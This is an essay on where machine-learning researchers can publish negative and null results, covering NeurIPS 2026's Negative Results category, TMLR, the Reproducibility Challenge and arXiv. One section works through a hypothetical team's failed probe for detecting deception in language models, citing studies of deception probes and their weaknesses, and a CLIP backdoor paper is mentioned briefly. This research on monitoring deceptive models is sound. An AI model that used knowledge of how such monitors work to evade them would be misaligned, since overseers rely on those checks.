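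Anyone hoping to improve a similar model in a low-resource language can now skip this recipe, or at least try something else first. Testing two selection techniques and two models makes it less likely that one unlucky choice caused the failure. Chance also matters far less with the full XNLI test set, which has about 5,000 sentence pairs per language, than with the 30 questions of AIME'24.

The title is still broader than results from two models and two tasks can support, and better ways of choosing the neurons may exist. The result also does not show that language-specific neurons do not exist. For example, a neuron could respond reliably to Hindi because it detects Hindi words, yet not help the model determine whether one Hindi sentence follows from another.

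### Venues that stopped

Attempts to create a venue for negative results go back at least to 1997, when Prechelt's *Why We Need an Explicit Forum for Negative Results* announced such a forum in a computer science journal. It is unclear what became of the forum.

In April 2006, Nastase and Szpakowicz, two researchers at the University of Ottawa, started the *Journal of Interesting Negative Results*, an online journal for NLP and machine learning. They invited full papers about compelling ideas that thorough experiments had proved wrong, as well as shorter pieces such as counterexamples to published results (Nastase and Szpakowicz, 2006). Full papers had to include reproducible experiments and explain why the idea had failed. When the first article came out, the editors hoped to arrange a printed version with a major publisher once the journal was established, but it never got that far. The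 Insights organisers count only one issue, from 2008.

By June 2010 submissions had stalled. Nastase and Szpakowicz (2010), in *be positive about the negative (JINR plug inside)*, joked that computational linguists must have had "a most successful year", since hardly anybody had failures to report. It gave them some hope that ACL's annual conference had just introduced a category for negative results, and they suggested that authors could expand those papers for the journal. But according to the Association for Computational Linguistics proceedings from 2022, that category also attracted too few submissions, and the conference dropped it. The editors are not known to have announced the journal's closure or explained it, so a lack of submissions is only the probable cause.

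*Failure Is an Orphan (Let's Adopt)* (Szpakowicz, 2010) offers a reason why authors stayed away. Researchers need publications for their careers and expect reviewers, who are researchers themselves, to reject papers that show no improvement. A new journal could change the reviewing but had little prestige to offer. Writing for it also took at least as much work as writing a good positive paper, because authors had to explain the failure.

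Data mining had a smaller venture in the same year. Giraud-Carrier (2010), in *SIGKDD Special Issue on Negative Results*, asked for papers of two to five pages describing what the authors had tried, what they had expected, what happened and what could be learned. The papers appeared in a special issue of *SIGKDD Explorations*, a data mining periodical, with an editorial called *On the importance of sharing negative results* (2010). researchr's *SIGKDD Explorations* lists at least six other papers. One argues that latent semantic indexing, a technique for finding documents by related words, fails on a standard set of test collections. Another shows how to build models that seem to predict random data. A special issue is meant to appear only once, so this one didn't fail in the way the journal did.

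The Workshop on Negative Results in Computer Vision took place on 26 July 2017 in Honolulu, at CVPR, one of the field's largest conferences. Its call welcomed most definitions of a negative result but discouraged "half-baked results". The nine organisers included some of the best-known people in the field, such as Jitendra Malik and Alexei Efros. Even so, the programme in CVPR (2017) lists only four contributed talks, alongside five invited ones. One of the four, *Negative Results in Computer Vision* (Borji, 2017), was an essay about negative results rather than a report of one. Another was titled *No Need to Worry About Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, which is a strong conclusion to draw from failed attacks, since someone else may build a better one.

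CVPR's open-access proceedings contain papers from more than half of that year's 44 workshops, but this workshop is not listed among them. It does not seem to have become a series, and the reason is unknown.

Insights requires less of authors than the Ottawa journal did. It accepts many kinds of result, and its papers are short and appear in an archive that NLP researchers already use. The field is also much larger than it was in 2008, so a small share of it can fill a volume. A link to a big conference cannot fully explain why Insights has lasted, because the computer vision workshop had one too. The organisers' persistence may matter as much, since four of the six people who organised Insights in 2022 were still organising it in 2026.

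## The "Negative Results" category at NeurIPS 2026

In April 2026 NeurIPS announced that everyone submitting to its main track would have to choose one of five contribution types, which reviewers use to interpret the review criteria. One of these types is Negative Results. A main-track paper carries more prestige than a workshop paper, so researchers have a stronger reason to write up a failure for this category than for ICBINB or Insights, although few failures meet its requirements.

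### Five types and one review form

NeurIPS (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to encourage a wider range of papers, though it expected most authors to choose General. The last column of the table comes from the NeurIPS (2026) reviewer guidelines.

| Type | Main contribution | How reviewers adjust |
|---|---|---|
| General | anything that fits no other type | usual criteria |
| Theory | theoretical analysis and proofs | experiments are unnecessary |
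| Use-Inspired | an approach designed for a specific real-world use | unusual datasets are welcome if they suit the use |
| Concept & Feasibility | a highly novel idea, too big to validate in one paper | high bar for significance and originality |
| Negative Results | understanding a negative result | high bar for significance and originality |

Reviewers fill in the same form for every type of paper. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asks them to score quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) and then give an overall score from 1 to 6. The type affects how they score. For instance, a lack of experiments shouldn't count against a Theory paper. Area chairs have to consider whether reviewers are adapting fairly to each type.

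The definitions of the overall scores don't change, however. To earn a 5 ("accept"), a paper must matter a great deal to some branch of AI, or a fair amount to more than one. A paper with well-known results is one example given for a 1 ("strong reject"), and a reviewer might count a predictable failure as a well-known result.

Neither authors nor reviewers can change a paper's type after submission, because reviewers base their recommendations on it. This rule is reasonable, since a late switch would leave a paper with reviews written to the wrong criteria, but it makes the choice of type risky for authors. If a reviewer finds a negative result sound but unsurprising, nobody can move the paper to General, where results don't have to be surprising. NeurIPS also rejects, without review, papers that authors submit under two types at once.

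The General category is a viable alternative for negative results about existing methods. Its criteria give credit for new insights from evaluating such methods, and NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) encourages in-depth analysis of their limitations. However, reviewers in this category also consider, among other things, whether the work handles a difficult task better than earlier work did, which a negative result usually doesn't.

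### What a negative result has to show

To meet the quality criterion, authors must provide deeper analysis than a report that an experiment did not turn out "as expected or hoped". This can be careful experiments guided by a conjecture about the cause, rigorous proofs, or both. ICBINB's organisers also asked for an investigation in 2026, but accepted that authors might not find the answer.

*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) defends a similar standard. It argues that a convincing negative result often requires stronger controls than a small improvement does, and that the contribution lies in establishing why a method failed, under what conditions it fails and what must change. NeurIPS, however, lets authors leave the last of these to future work. This helps people who have abandoned a project, because they would probably have continued if they had known how to fix it.

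The clarity criterion is the same as for any other paper. To be significant, a negative result must change how researchers approach an important question, or show that they should approach it differently. The failure of something that few people would need or want does not qualify.

Lastly, the result must be surprising, meaning that it contradicts a popular belief. NeurIPS's example of a result that fails this test is that a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a straight line, cannot separate groups that only a curve divides. This result matters a great deal, and one can prove it rigorously and explain it clearly, but readers either know it already or would not be surprised by it.

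The requirement that results be surprising excludes most abandoned projects. When a team's new method fails, nobody outside the team has heard of it, so the failure doesn't contradict a popular belief. It can qualify only if the experiments disprove an assumption that the method relied on and that many researchers share, in which case the paper would be mostly about that assumption.

### The two model papers

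NeurIPS named two older papers that would fit the category. The first, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), proves that several reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible.

Suppose a court uses a score between 0 and 1 to estimate each defendant's chance of reoffending. One definition of fairness is that the score should mean the same thing in every group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, whichever group they belong to. Another is that people who go on to reoffend should have the same average score, x, in every group. A third requires the same of people who do not reoffend, whose average score is y. If a fraction p of a group reoffends, the first definition makes the group's average score equal to p. Therefore

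px + (1 − p)y = p, which gives y = (1 − x)p/(1 − p).

If two groups have different values of p, this formula gives them different values of y unless x = 1, in which case y = 0 and the score predicts perfectly. So no imperfect score can satisfy all three definitions when the groups reoffend at different rates. For example, if the rates are 50% and 20% and x is 0.7 in both groups, people who do not reoffend have an average score of 0.3 in the first group and 0.075 in the second.

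The second model paper is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Researchers had believed that neural networks, like older models, do well on new data (generalise) either because they are too simple to memorise their training data or because explicit penalties (regularisation) discourage memorising. Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks memorised the labels, which showed that they were not too simple to memorise real data. Explicit regularisation was not the explanation either, because networks could still generalise without it. The team speculated that the training algorithm might favour solutions that generalise, but their main result was that the usual explanations were inadequate.

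Neither paper resembles an abandoned project. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a theorem, rather than trying to build a fair score and giving up. Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment in which the networks learned everything they were given, and this result contradicted a theory. Someone who drops a project usually has a method that did not work and no clear idea of which belief its failure contradicts.

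The importance of both papers was also well established by 2026. They show reviewers what an excellent negative result looks like, but not how good one has to be to be accepted.

A third example is closer to everyday research. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports negative results from tests of AI for healthcare. NeurIPS put it in a different track, Evaluations & Datasets, because it focuses mainly on experimental evaluation. That track has its own review form. In the track's call for papers, NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to explain what claims their evaluation supports, under what assumptions and with what limitations. Accepted papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers, so this track may be a better choice for a negative result that consists mostly of measurements. Authors have to choose beforehand, though, because NeurIPS does not let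 papers switch tracks either.

### An example: a probe for deception

A hypothetical AI safety team wants to detect when a language model is being deceptive. It uses a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and predicts whether its answer is deceptive. The team has designed a probe that combines activations from several of the model's layers, and the baseline is a linear probe that uses only one layer. The new probe does no better than the baseline on two models, and the team drops it after three weeks.

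The team should first check whether the result is null or inconclusive. A common measure for probes is AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If both probes have an AUC of about 0.8 on 100 deceptive and 100 honest answers, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.06, by a standard approximation.

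Gains in this area can be much smaller than that. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which analysed 2,000 deception probes, reports that selecting a single probe for all kinds of deception raised AUC by 0.032. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.03, the team would need roughly 900 answers of each kind for each model, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two probes' AUC estimates. The team should also tune the new probe as extensively as the baseline.

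If the new probe still shows no gain, the team has a decent null result, but a paper that only reported this would fail the quality criterion. The team also needs an explanation and experiments that could prove it wrong. One possible explanation is that both probes pick up the same signal, so the extra layers add nothing. The team could test this with iterative nullspace projection: train a linear probe, remove the direction it uses from the activations, and repeat until no linear probe works. If the new probe also drops to chance once the baseline's directions are gone, the two probably depend on the same information.

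*Caught in the Act* (2025) used this technique to count the directions related to deception, and a second check to see what information the probes relied on. The purpose was to make sure the probes were detecting deception and not something merely correlated with it. The paper covered six models and compared the probes with two versions of GPT-4o that judged only the text. The hypothetical team would want to test a similar number of models, because a result from two models may only reflect how those two were trained.

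The significance criterion is partly met, since many people want a way to detect deception. But the failure of one design would hardly change how they look for it. The result might change that if the team showed that a whole family of more elaborate probes fails for the same reason, and that researchers should work on something else. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* has a finding of this kind. The design of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, far more than the choice of layer did, which gives researchers a good reason to spend less time on layers.

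Originality is the hardest criterion to meet, because only the team expected its probe to win. The paper needs to challenge a belief that others hold, such as the belief that deception has one internal signature that a good enough probe would find. But *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* has already challenged this one. It found that matching probes to particular types of deception could raise AUC by up to 0.108, three times the gain from a single probe. That is an upper limit, because the matching used the test results, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that much of the gain may be achievable when the type of deception is known in advance.

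The paper came out in February 2026. NeurIPS let authors treat work that appeared after 1 March 2026 as contemporaneous, so reviewers would not reject a submission for comparing badly with it. A team submitting in May would therefore have had to treat this paper as prior work and add something to it, such as evidence that elaborate probes fail even when the type of deception is known.

The team would not need to produce a better probe, but the project would probably take several months instead of three weeks. The paper would be about how models represent deception, and the original probe might take up a page of it. The team also cannot know beforehand whether the extra work will be worthwhile, because the explanation may turn out to be a bug or something everyone already suspected.

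Submitting early and filling the gaps later would be risky. Authors can report new results when they reply to reviewers, but the original submission remains the basis for the decision.

### Trying a workshop first

Starting with a workshop paper takes less work. NeurIPS allows authors to submit work that they have already sent to a non-archival workshop, and tells reviewers who recognise it not to mention the workshop in their reviews. Authors can also have a paper under review at both at the same time. In 2026 the team could have presented a short version at ICBINB on 27 April, heard what people thought was missing, and submitted to NeurIPS by 6 May. Those nine days would be enough to rewrite the introduction but not to run many new experiments.

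NeurIPS allows up to nine pages of main text, compared with four at ICBINB, so authors have more room to show that the test was fair. Neither venue requires reviewers to read supplementary material.

NeurIPS treats an archival paper by any of the same authors, including one from a workshop, as prior work, and may reject a submission that adds too little to it. It also forbids authors to send a paper to an archival venue while NeurIPS is reviewing it. The Insights deadline, 1 June, fell during the review period, so an author whose paper NeurIPS rejected on 24 September had already missed Insights for the year.

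If NeurIPS rejects a paper, its authors have two weeks to choose whether to make it public under their own names on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for reviewing. The paper appears there as rejected and does not count as a NeurIPS publication, but other researchers can find it.

### Is the bar too high?

The best argument for the high bar is that reviewers are scarce and there is no limit to the number of ideas that can fail. Submissions to the main track rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers in 2025, fewer than one per paper, and each paper needs several reviews. It had to recruit more area chairs from people who nominated themselves, and many were new to the job. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end discussions with authors. If every submission in 2025 had come with a second paper about a failed idea, there would have been more than 43,000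 papers to review.

AI makes such a flood easier to imagine. NeurIPS (2026) ran an AI-text detector on the 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track, and it classified 273 of them (28%) as entirely AI-written. Position papers argue for a point of view and don't need experiments, so they are easier to generate than experimental papers. But the AI Scientist has already produced a null result good enough for a workshop.

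There is also a statistical argument for preferring surprising failures. In the example of the 100 ideas, a null result lowered an idea's chance of working only from 10% to about 2%, so researchers learned little. If the chance had started at 50%, a null result from the same test would have lowered it to about 17%, a much bigger change. Lowering it to 5% would take a test with 95% power, so a conference that favors surprising failures also has good reason to demand unusually careful experiments.

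The best argument against the high bar is that a null result can be useful without being surprising. Its usefulness also depends on how many people would otherwise try the same thing. If 20 teams are each about to spend three weeks on multi-layer probes, a sound report that these don't help could save them more than a year of work in total, even if half of them already doubted the probes would work. The report would be useful even if it didn't explain the failure, provided the test was good.

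Readers also need ordinary null results to judge ordinary successes. In the earlier example of five teams testing the same ideas, readers could recognise a lucky success by seeing four null results next to it. None of those four would contradict a popular belief, because a single published success seldom creates one. If NeurIPS accepts only failures that overturn something well known, most false claims in its proceedings will have no contrary evidence beside them. Authors can submit retests of published claims to reproducibility venues, but not failures of methods that nobody has published.

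The high bar also creates a double standard. A paper on a method with a modest gain faces the ordinary standards for significance and originality if submitted as a General paper, while an equally careful paper showing no gain faces higher standards if submitted under Negative Results. NeurIPS reported that space played a negligible role in its 2025 decisions, so a shortage of space doesn't justify the difference. The shortage of reviewers is a better justification, but it also applies to papers with modest gains.

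On balance, the high standard is defensible for a conference that most researchers use to find the year's most important work. But the category can't do much about the file-drawer problem, because unpublished null results are typically unexplained and not very surprising.

### Numbers so far, and other conferences

NeurIPS does not seem to have published how many papers it received or accepted under each contribution type in 2026. Its October newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026) gives figures for tutorials and for papers from journals but none for contribution types. The most recent overall acceptance rate available is 24.52%, from 2025, before the types existed. That rate can't be used to estimate the acceptance rate for negative results, which could be lower because of the high bar, or higher if only authors with very strong papers chose the label.

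The number of submissions to the category would be at least as informative as the acceptance rate. ACL's annual conference dropped its category for negative results after too few people submitted. NeurIPS is much larger, but its authors can avoid the high bar by choosing General, so a low count would not necessarily mean that few people submitted negative results.

It is unclear whether the other two leading machine learning conferences, ICLR and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), have a similar category. A list of accepted ICML papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, gives each paper's subject area and whether it was a poster or a talk, but not its contribution type. This is weak evidence that ICML has no such category, since a conference could use contribution types during review without publishing them.

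## Transactions on Machine Learning Research and the Reproducibility Challenge

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accepts papers for being correct, whether or not they are important or surprising. It opened in March 2022 and takes submissions nearly all year, though it paused them for about five weeks from early December in each of the past two winters (TMLR, 2026). It can publish null results that are too ordinary for the Negative Results category at NeurIPS. TMLR also reviews papers for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which tests published claims and became a NeurIPS track in 2026.

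### The journal's two questions

In TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, the editors ask reviewers whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in its findings. The paper must also communicate those findings clearly.

The first question is the more important. If the claims go further than the evidence, authors can either run more experiments or narrow the claims. Narrowing the claims makes this criterion manageable for a null result. The hypothetical team with the multi-layer deception probe could not show that combining layers never helps, because that would take many models and designs, but one adequate test could show that its probe is unlikely to raise AUC by more than 0.03 on two particular models.

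The second question is deliberately easy to satisfy. Reviewers who are unsure whether anyone would be interested should assume that someone would. They may not reject a paper because it doesn't set a benchmark record or because its method isn't novel enough. The editors avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", and judge importance separately, through certifications, which are labels they attach to some papers after acceptance. To get its paper accepted, the team would not have to explain why the extra layers add nothing, or show that anybody had expected them to help.

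However, narrowing a claim makes it less interesting as well as easier to support. A report that a single run on AIME'24 showed no gain may be true, but readers can do little with it. An inconclusive result should therefore fail the second question even if every sentence in the paper is true. TMLR gives a similar example of students who re-run a published paper's experiments for a class. Their report is unlikely to interest readers unless it offers more general insights.

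TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* tell reviewers to accept papers that meet the journal's criteria even if the contribution is modest. The guidelines list nine kinds of suitable paper, including reproducibility studies but not negative results. An author whose own method failed would probably do best to present the work as one of the listed kinds, an experimental study that gives new insight into how learning systems behave.

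Reviewers don't always apply the second question, about interest, as generously as they should. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a researcher, Kirsch, chose TMLR because it explicitly invites reproducibility studies, but still had to push back forcefully against indifferent reviewers before they accepted his paper. This is a single anecdote, but the question about interest is meant to overcome such indifference.

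Clear examples of negative results for new methods are hard to find in TMLR because the journal publishes hundreds of papers each year and has certifications for reproductions and surveys but none for negative results.

A preprint from outside the journal shows what a suitable claim might look like. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) studies deepfake detection in compressed video. Researchers usually respond to compression by changing a detector's architecture, and this study's detector, CAFRL, adds streams that process frequency information. CAFRL as first specified seemed to perform worse than the alternative. Changing the whole training recipe removed that deficit, but the frequency streams gave no detectable gain once the recipes matched. The paper limits this conclusion to the one design it tested.

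If the team had stopped after the first comparison, it would have reported that the detector was worse, when the training recipe had caused that result. A reviewer answering TMLR's first question should catch a mistake like this if they think to ask how each model was trained.

### Review times, acceptance and quotas

An action editor, similar to an area chair at a conference, handles each submission and recruits at least three reviewers. Reviewers have two weeks for papers of up to 12 pages and four weeks for longer ones. They then discuss the paper with the authors, who can revise it as often as they like during the discussion. In TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the editors say they aim for a final decision about nine weeks after submission but do not guarantee it.

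In practice, decisions take longer. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) gives a median of 97 days for short papers, six days more than in 2023, and 113 days for long ones. It puts the figure for NeurIPS 2024 at 126 days. If every editor and reviewer had met their deadlines, a TMLR decision would have taken 60 to 70 days.

Much of the delay comes after the reviews are in. Robertson (2026), in *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, collected the dates of 4,865 decisions from OpenReview. TMLR's guidance implies a decision within five weeks of the third review, but 82.5% of papers waited longer, and the median wait was 45 days. Papers with long waits were rejected only slightly more often. The rejection rate was 27% for papers that waited 15 to 35 days and 31% for those that waited 75 to 100 days.

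In 2024 TMLR accepted 69% of the papers that reached a decision after review, or 51% when papers that authors withdrew or editors rejected without review are included. ICLR accepted about 39% of the submissions to its 2026 conference that reached a decision, and 27.4% of all valid submissions (ICLR, 2026). TMLR's rate is nearly twice as high on either measure.

The comparison is rough, because authors with a striking result are more likely to try a conference first. The TMLR figures also combine all kinds of papers, so they do not show whether null results do better or worse than average.

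TMLR now limits how many papers each author can submit per year. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, explains the rule. Every author starts the year with a budget of 2, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

1 / (1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + … + 1/a^p).

TMLR chose its settings so that someone who always writes alone can submit two papers a year and someone who always has eight co-authors can submit nine. This makes p about 0.54. A paper with three authors then counts as about 0.45 of a submission against each author's allowance, so a researcher who always has two co-authors can submit four papers a year. Reviewers and action editors get twice the allowance.

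Every submission counts toward the limit, including those that editors reject without review. A null result therefore leaves every co-author with fewer submissions for other papers. Few people will reach the limit by writing up failures, but a senior researcher who supervises many projects may prefer to save submissions for successes.

Researchers can submit a null result to TMLR after presenting it at a non-archival workshop such as ICBINB, but not after publishing it at an archival one, because the journal does not accept expanded versions of archival papers. Insights is archival, so publishing a four-page paper there rules out a longer version in TMLR.

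If TMLR rejects a paper after review, the paper and its reviews stay on OpenReview, so other researchers can read even a rejected null result and the reviewers' objections to it. Authors who would be embarrassed by those objections may see this as a drawback. They remain anonymous unless they choose to reveal their names, but if they do, they cannot submit a revised version.

Editors and reviewers recommend only some accepted papers for the track in which NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML present work from journals. NeurIPS (2026) lists 88 papers for this December, 64 of them from TMLR. The journal published more than 900 papers in 2024, so most authors cannot expect a place, and a modest null result is unlikely to be chosen.

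Safety researchers may also be able to submit to the Alignment Journal, a specialised journal that began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Its reviewers would probably care more about a failed safety method than most TMLR reviewers would.

### From a challenge to a NeurIPS track

Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) at ICLR in 2018. Participants chose a published paper, tried to reproduce its results and reported what happened. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes the early editions as mainly educational. Some university courses, such as one at the University of Amsterdam, built their whole curriculum around the challenge.

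Reproductions bring researchers little credit because they don't introduce a method or break a record. The challenge's organisers tried to change this by finding better places to publish them. Early reports appeared in *ReScience*, an open journal for reproductions of computational research. In 2022 and 2023 authors could present posters at NeurIPS, and in 2023 the organisers moved publication from *ReScience* to TMLR. The first in-person MLRC conference took place at Princeton University on 21 August 2025. Its call for papers required papers to be accepted by TMLR before they could be presented there (Sinha (2024), in *[CFP] ML Reproducibility Challenge 2025*).

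The organisers also came to expect more from submissions. They found that few papers are wholly reproducible or wholly irreproducible, and that the most useful reports tested specific claims in new settings. They now invite studies that test whether a result holds on other datasets or models, or that compare many related papers. They value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation.

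TMLR awarded 8 Reproducibility Certifications in 2023 and 22 in 2024. The 2024 certifications went to only about 2% of the papers it published that year.

### The route to Sydney

To take part in the 2026 track, authors first had to submit their paper to TMLR and get it accepted, either as it stood or with minor revisions, by 30 September 2026. The eligibility window opened on 20 June 2025. (Both NeurIPS's announcement and its call for papers apply this date to submission in one place and to acceptance in another.)

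The paper then needed a Reproducibility Certification, which an action editor proposes and at least one editor-in-chief approves. To qualify, a paper must have reproducing other published work as its main purpose and do substantially more than a simple check, for example by adding baselines or ablations. A paper that reports only that a result did not replicate might meet TMLR's two acceptance criteria and still not qualify for the certification.

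In May, for instance, TMLR (2026) announced a certification for a paper that revisits "Edit Away and My Face Will not Stay", a defence against malicious AI editing of people's photos. A June digest from TMLR (2026) announced another for *Towards Representation Backdoor on CLIP via Concept Confusion*, whose title suggests a new attack, so the editors may interpret the rule loosely.

Next, the authors or TMLR's editors had to put the paper forward. Authors could register their interest while TMLR was still reviewing the paper, preferably by 4 June, or nominate it after acceptance. The MLRC committee then carried out what NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes as a "light compatibility review", mainly checking whether the paper fitted the track and whether it should be a talk or a poster. Authors were due to hear back on 7 October.

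Anyone who submitted to TMLR as late as 4 June had 118 days until the final deadline. The median wait in 2024 was 97 days for a short paper and 113 for a long one, so at that pace nearly half of the long papers would have missed the deadline.

Authors will present their papers in Sydney during the conference, which runs from 6 to 13 December 2026. NeurIPS is also meeting in Atlanta and Paris, but this track is in Sydney only. The papers remain TMLR publications and do not enter the NeurIPS proceedings.

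NeurIPS does not seem to have published how many papers it accepted for the track in October. The 64 TMLR papers in its journal track can't be used to estimate the number, because no paper can be in both tracks. If TMLR had awarded certifications at the 2024 rate throughout the eligibility window, there would have been about 28 candidates. The true number of candidates could be well above this, since certifications nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

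### What the track leaves out

Submissions to the challenge must concern claims published in leading machine learning conferences and journals since 2025, so authors cannot submit their own failed, unpublished ideas. The deception-probe team could not enter with its own probe, but it could enter with a study of someone else's if that work had appeared at a suitable venue recently enough. TMLR itself has no cut-off date, so it can still publish a reproduction of an older paper, as long as nobody has already reproduced the same idea.

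An abandoned project may still contain a reproducibility study. Researchers who develop a new method usually begin by running the existing one, and sometimes it does not perform as published. For example, the compression experiment by Suzuki, Yamada and Tokunaga did not show the advantage that earlier studies had found for the conventional method. Their own variant would not suit the Reproducibility Challenge, but the missing advantage might, if they could rule out a problem with their set-up and the earlier studies were recent enough. Reviewers would also be easier to interest, because the work would then be about a claim that other people rely on.

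AI agents could make such studies much less work. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) was a public challenge, held from 15 July to 2 August, in which participants directed coding agents to test ICML papers claim by claim. They published logbooks of the experiments, including simplifications and failures, and an automated judge checked the logbooks. The MLRC track also welcomes reproductions by AI and research on how well such reproductions work. An agent that can re-run a published paper's experiments could presumably also run the missing controls for an abandoned project, but the track does not accept that kind of result.

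### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues consider reproducibility too narrow and want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers showing that published research is wrong or misleading. The big conferences generally cannot attach corrections to papers or retract them, as journals can, so a flawed paper stays in the proceedings unless its authors withdraw it, which they rarely do.

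The evidence for the proposal consists of cases in which criticism failed to reach readers. One researcher found that a paper on a new optimizer had used a badly tuned baseline. He said publicly that the field would not value a publication about this, and he documented it only on Twitter. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents, has nearly 14,000 citations, even though one of its two authors has said that the other's results were not reproducible. Readers could learn this only by piecing together comments scattered across the internet, as two researchers did in 2023.

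A critique can appear in a respected journal and still get little attention. A well-known 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that tiny changes to an image fool a classifier because the classifier relies on real patterns that people don't notice. The online journal Distill published a critique, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, the same year. The critique has 2% as many citations as the original paper.

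These cases show that criticism can be overlooked, but not how often. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience because little systematic evidence exists. The 2% figure is hard to interpret because a reply to a famous paper would probably get far fewer citations than the paper, wherever the reply was published. The right comparison is with replies published at large conferences.

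Some critiques do succeed. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent publications on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and concluded that many of the claimed improvements were not real. Their paper won an award at NeurIPS. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such success is unusually difficult, since reviewers may not care about the criticized work or may have connections to it. They add that some of the publications were already six years old, and that the field had wasted much effort in the meantime.

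Schaeffer and colleagues propose that reviewers judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and about something central to the original paper, and also consider how influential that paper is. The criticised authors could respond during the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original. Critics could not always stay anonymous during review, because they may need to cite public exchanges that reveal who they are. The proposal follows the example of the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, another kind of work that main-track reviewers had undervalued. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot, and they wrote a sample submission criticising a paper that ICLR had selected for a talk in 2025.

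They acknowledge two main risks. The track could attract petty or hostile submissions, including coordinated campaigns against researchers who wrote well-known papers. Critiques can also be wrong. One team reported that a defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" did not make image classifiers robust to attack, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Letting the original authors respond should catch some of these errors, though they could also use their responses to obstruct valid criticism.

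The 2026 reproducibility track fulfills part of the proposal. Koustuv Sinha, who chaired the 2025 Reproducibility Challenge, co-wrote the proposal.

| | Proposed track | 2026 reproducibility track |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | any serious error or misleading conclusion | whether published claims reproduce and generalise |
| Age of the original paper | no stated limit | published since 2025 |
| Review | special criteria, with a response from the original authors | TMLR's normal review, then a check of scope |
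| After acceptance | link to the original paper | TMLR publication and a presentation at NeurIPS |

The new track gives failed reproductions an official place at a leading conference, which should make them more visible and can help researchers catch mistakes early. But its cut-off date excludes most of the cases in the proposal, including Doc2Vec and the paper on adversarial examples, so it does little about mistakes that have been in the literature for years.

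The difference in subject is smaller than the names suggest. For example, several papers predicted that AI models would deteriorate rapidly if trained on the output of earlier models. Later work found little or no deterioration when the training data also included real data. The original experiments were reproducible, but their assumption was unrealistic. A similar critique of a recent paper could qualify for the 2026 track as a test of whether its claims generalise.

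Some critiques would still be awkward as reproducibility studies, though they could appear in a track for critiques. For example, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini objected that the InstaHide paper called its method for protecting training data private without defining what that meant. There was no precise claim for an experiment to refute.

The proposed track would also accept criticism of one's own work. In 2020 the Machine Learning Retrospectives workshops at ICML and NeurIPS similarly invited researchers to correct their earlier papers. But these opportunities are for people who have already published. An ordinary submission to TMLR is the better option for an idea that failed before publication. The author has to persuade reviewers that someone else might have tried it.

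## Preprints, forum posts and laboratory blogs

Researchers can also publish null results without peer review, usually on arXiv, the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, or the research blogs of large AI companies. Publication takes days instead of months, and many people who work on AI safety read these sites. But readers have to judge for themselves whether the idea or the test was at fault, and the author's name is often the easiest clue.

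### arXiv

Volunteer moderators at arXiv check that each submission is a scientific paper and fits its subject area. They can reject submissions but do not peer-review them, and they accept null results on the same terms as other results.

Newcomers to arXiv also need an endorsement. Until January 2026, an email address from a university or research institute was usually enough. Now arXiv endorses newcomers automatically only if they have such an address and have already co-authored a paper on the site. Anyone else has to find an established author in the same field who will vouch for them. The endorser should know the person or see the paper, but doesn't have to check that the work is correct.

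arXiv's endorsement requirement is an obstacle for people whose first project failed, because they have no earlier paper and may not know anyone who qualifies to endorse them. In an *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes asking arXiv for an accommodation because of a disability and being told "we cannot make exceptions".

Other rule changes respond to papers written with AI. Since October 2025, computer scientists can post review articles and position papers on arXiv only after a journal or conference has accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). HKUST Library quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers quick to write, especially those without new research results. A report of a failed experiment contains new results, so the rule shouldn't affect it, but an essay about what a team learned from several failures might count as a position paper.

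Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model now risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). The evidence has to be unmistakable, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. The Next Web points out that this rule will not catch papers that are fluent but wrong. A machine-written null result caused by a bug would get through.

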